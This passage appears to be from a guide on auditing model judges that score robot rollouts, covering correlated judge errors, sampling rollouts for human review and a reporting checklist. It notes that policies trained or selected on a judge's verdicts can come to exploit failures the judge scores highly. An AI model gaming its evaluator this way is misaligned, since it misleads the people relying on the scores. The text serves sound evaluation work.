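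Adding more models wouldn't remove the hardest cases. Eleven judges were all wrong on the same 59 rollouts, not counting the two judges that nearly always answer "failure".

Disagreement between models is more useful for deciding which rollouts people should review. An evaluator can have people label all the disputed rollouts and a random sample of the rest, then weight the two groups by their size. The random sample is essential because reviewing only the disputed rollouts would have missed the 134 on which the three strongest models all gave the same wrong verdict.

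### Repeating the audit and reporting it

An audit's results apply to the policy as it was when the rollouts were recorded. Further training changes how often and how the robot fails, so the evaluator should draw and label a new sample afterwards. This is most urgent when the judge's verdicts served as the training reward. Before training, the evaluator can check which failures the judge scores highly, as in the drawer experiment, to learn what to look for in the new sample. If the evaluator uses the judge's score to choose the best of many policies, the chosen policy also needs a new audit.

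Wu and Gao disclose the exact version of GPT-5, the full prompt and the number of frames, so others can repeat their check. A report that relies on a judge should state:

- which model, classifier or group of people judged the rollouts, with the version, prompt and threshold of any model
- what the judge received: camera views, number of frames, sensor readings, and any account written by the agent itself
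- the written success criterion, including when it applies and what counts as "cannot tell"
- who or what supplied the reference labels, from what evidence, and how often two raters agreed
- how the evaluator chose the audited rollouts, and whether they came from the same systems and the same kind of video as the reported score
- the number of correct acceptances, false successes, missed successes and correct rejections for each system, as counts and not only as percentages
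- the success rate before and after correction, with its margin and the number of rollouts
- whether any system had trained on this judge's verdicts or won selection by them, and whether the audit came before or after.
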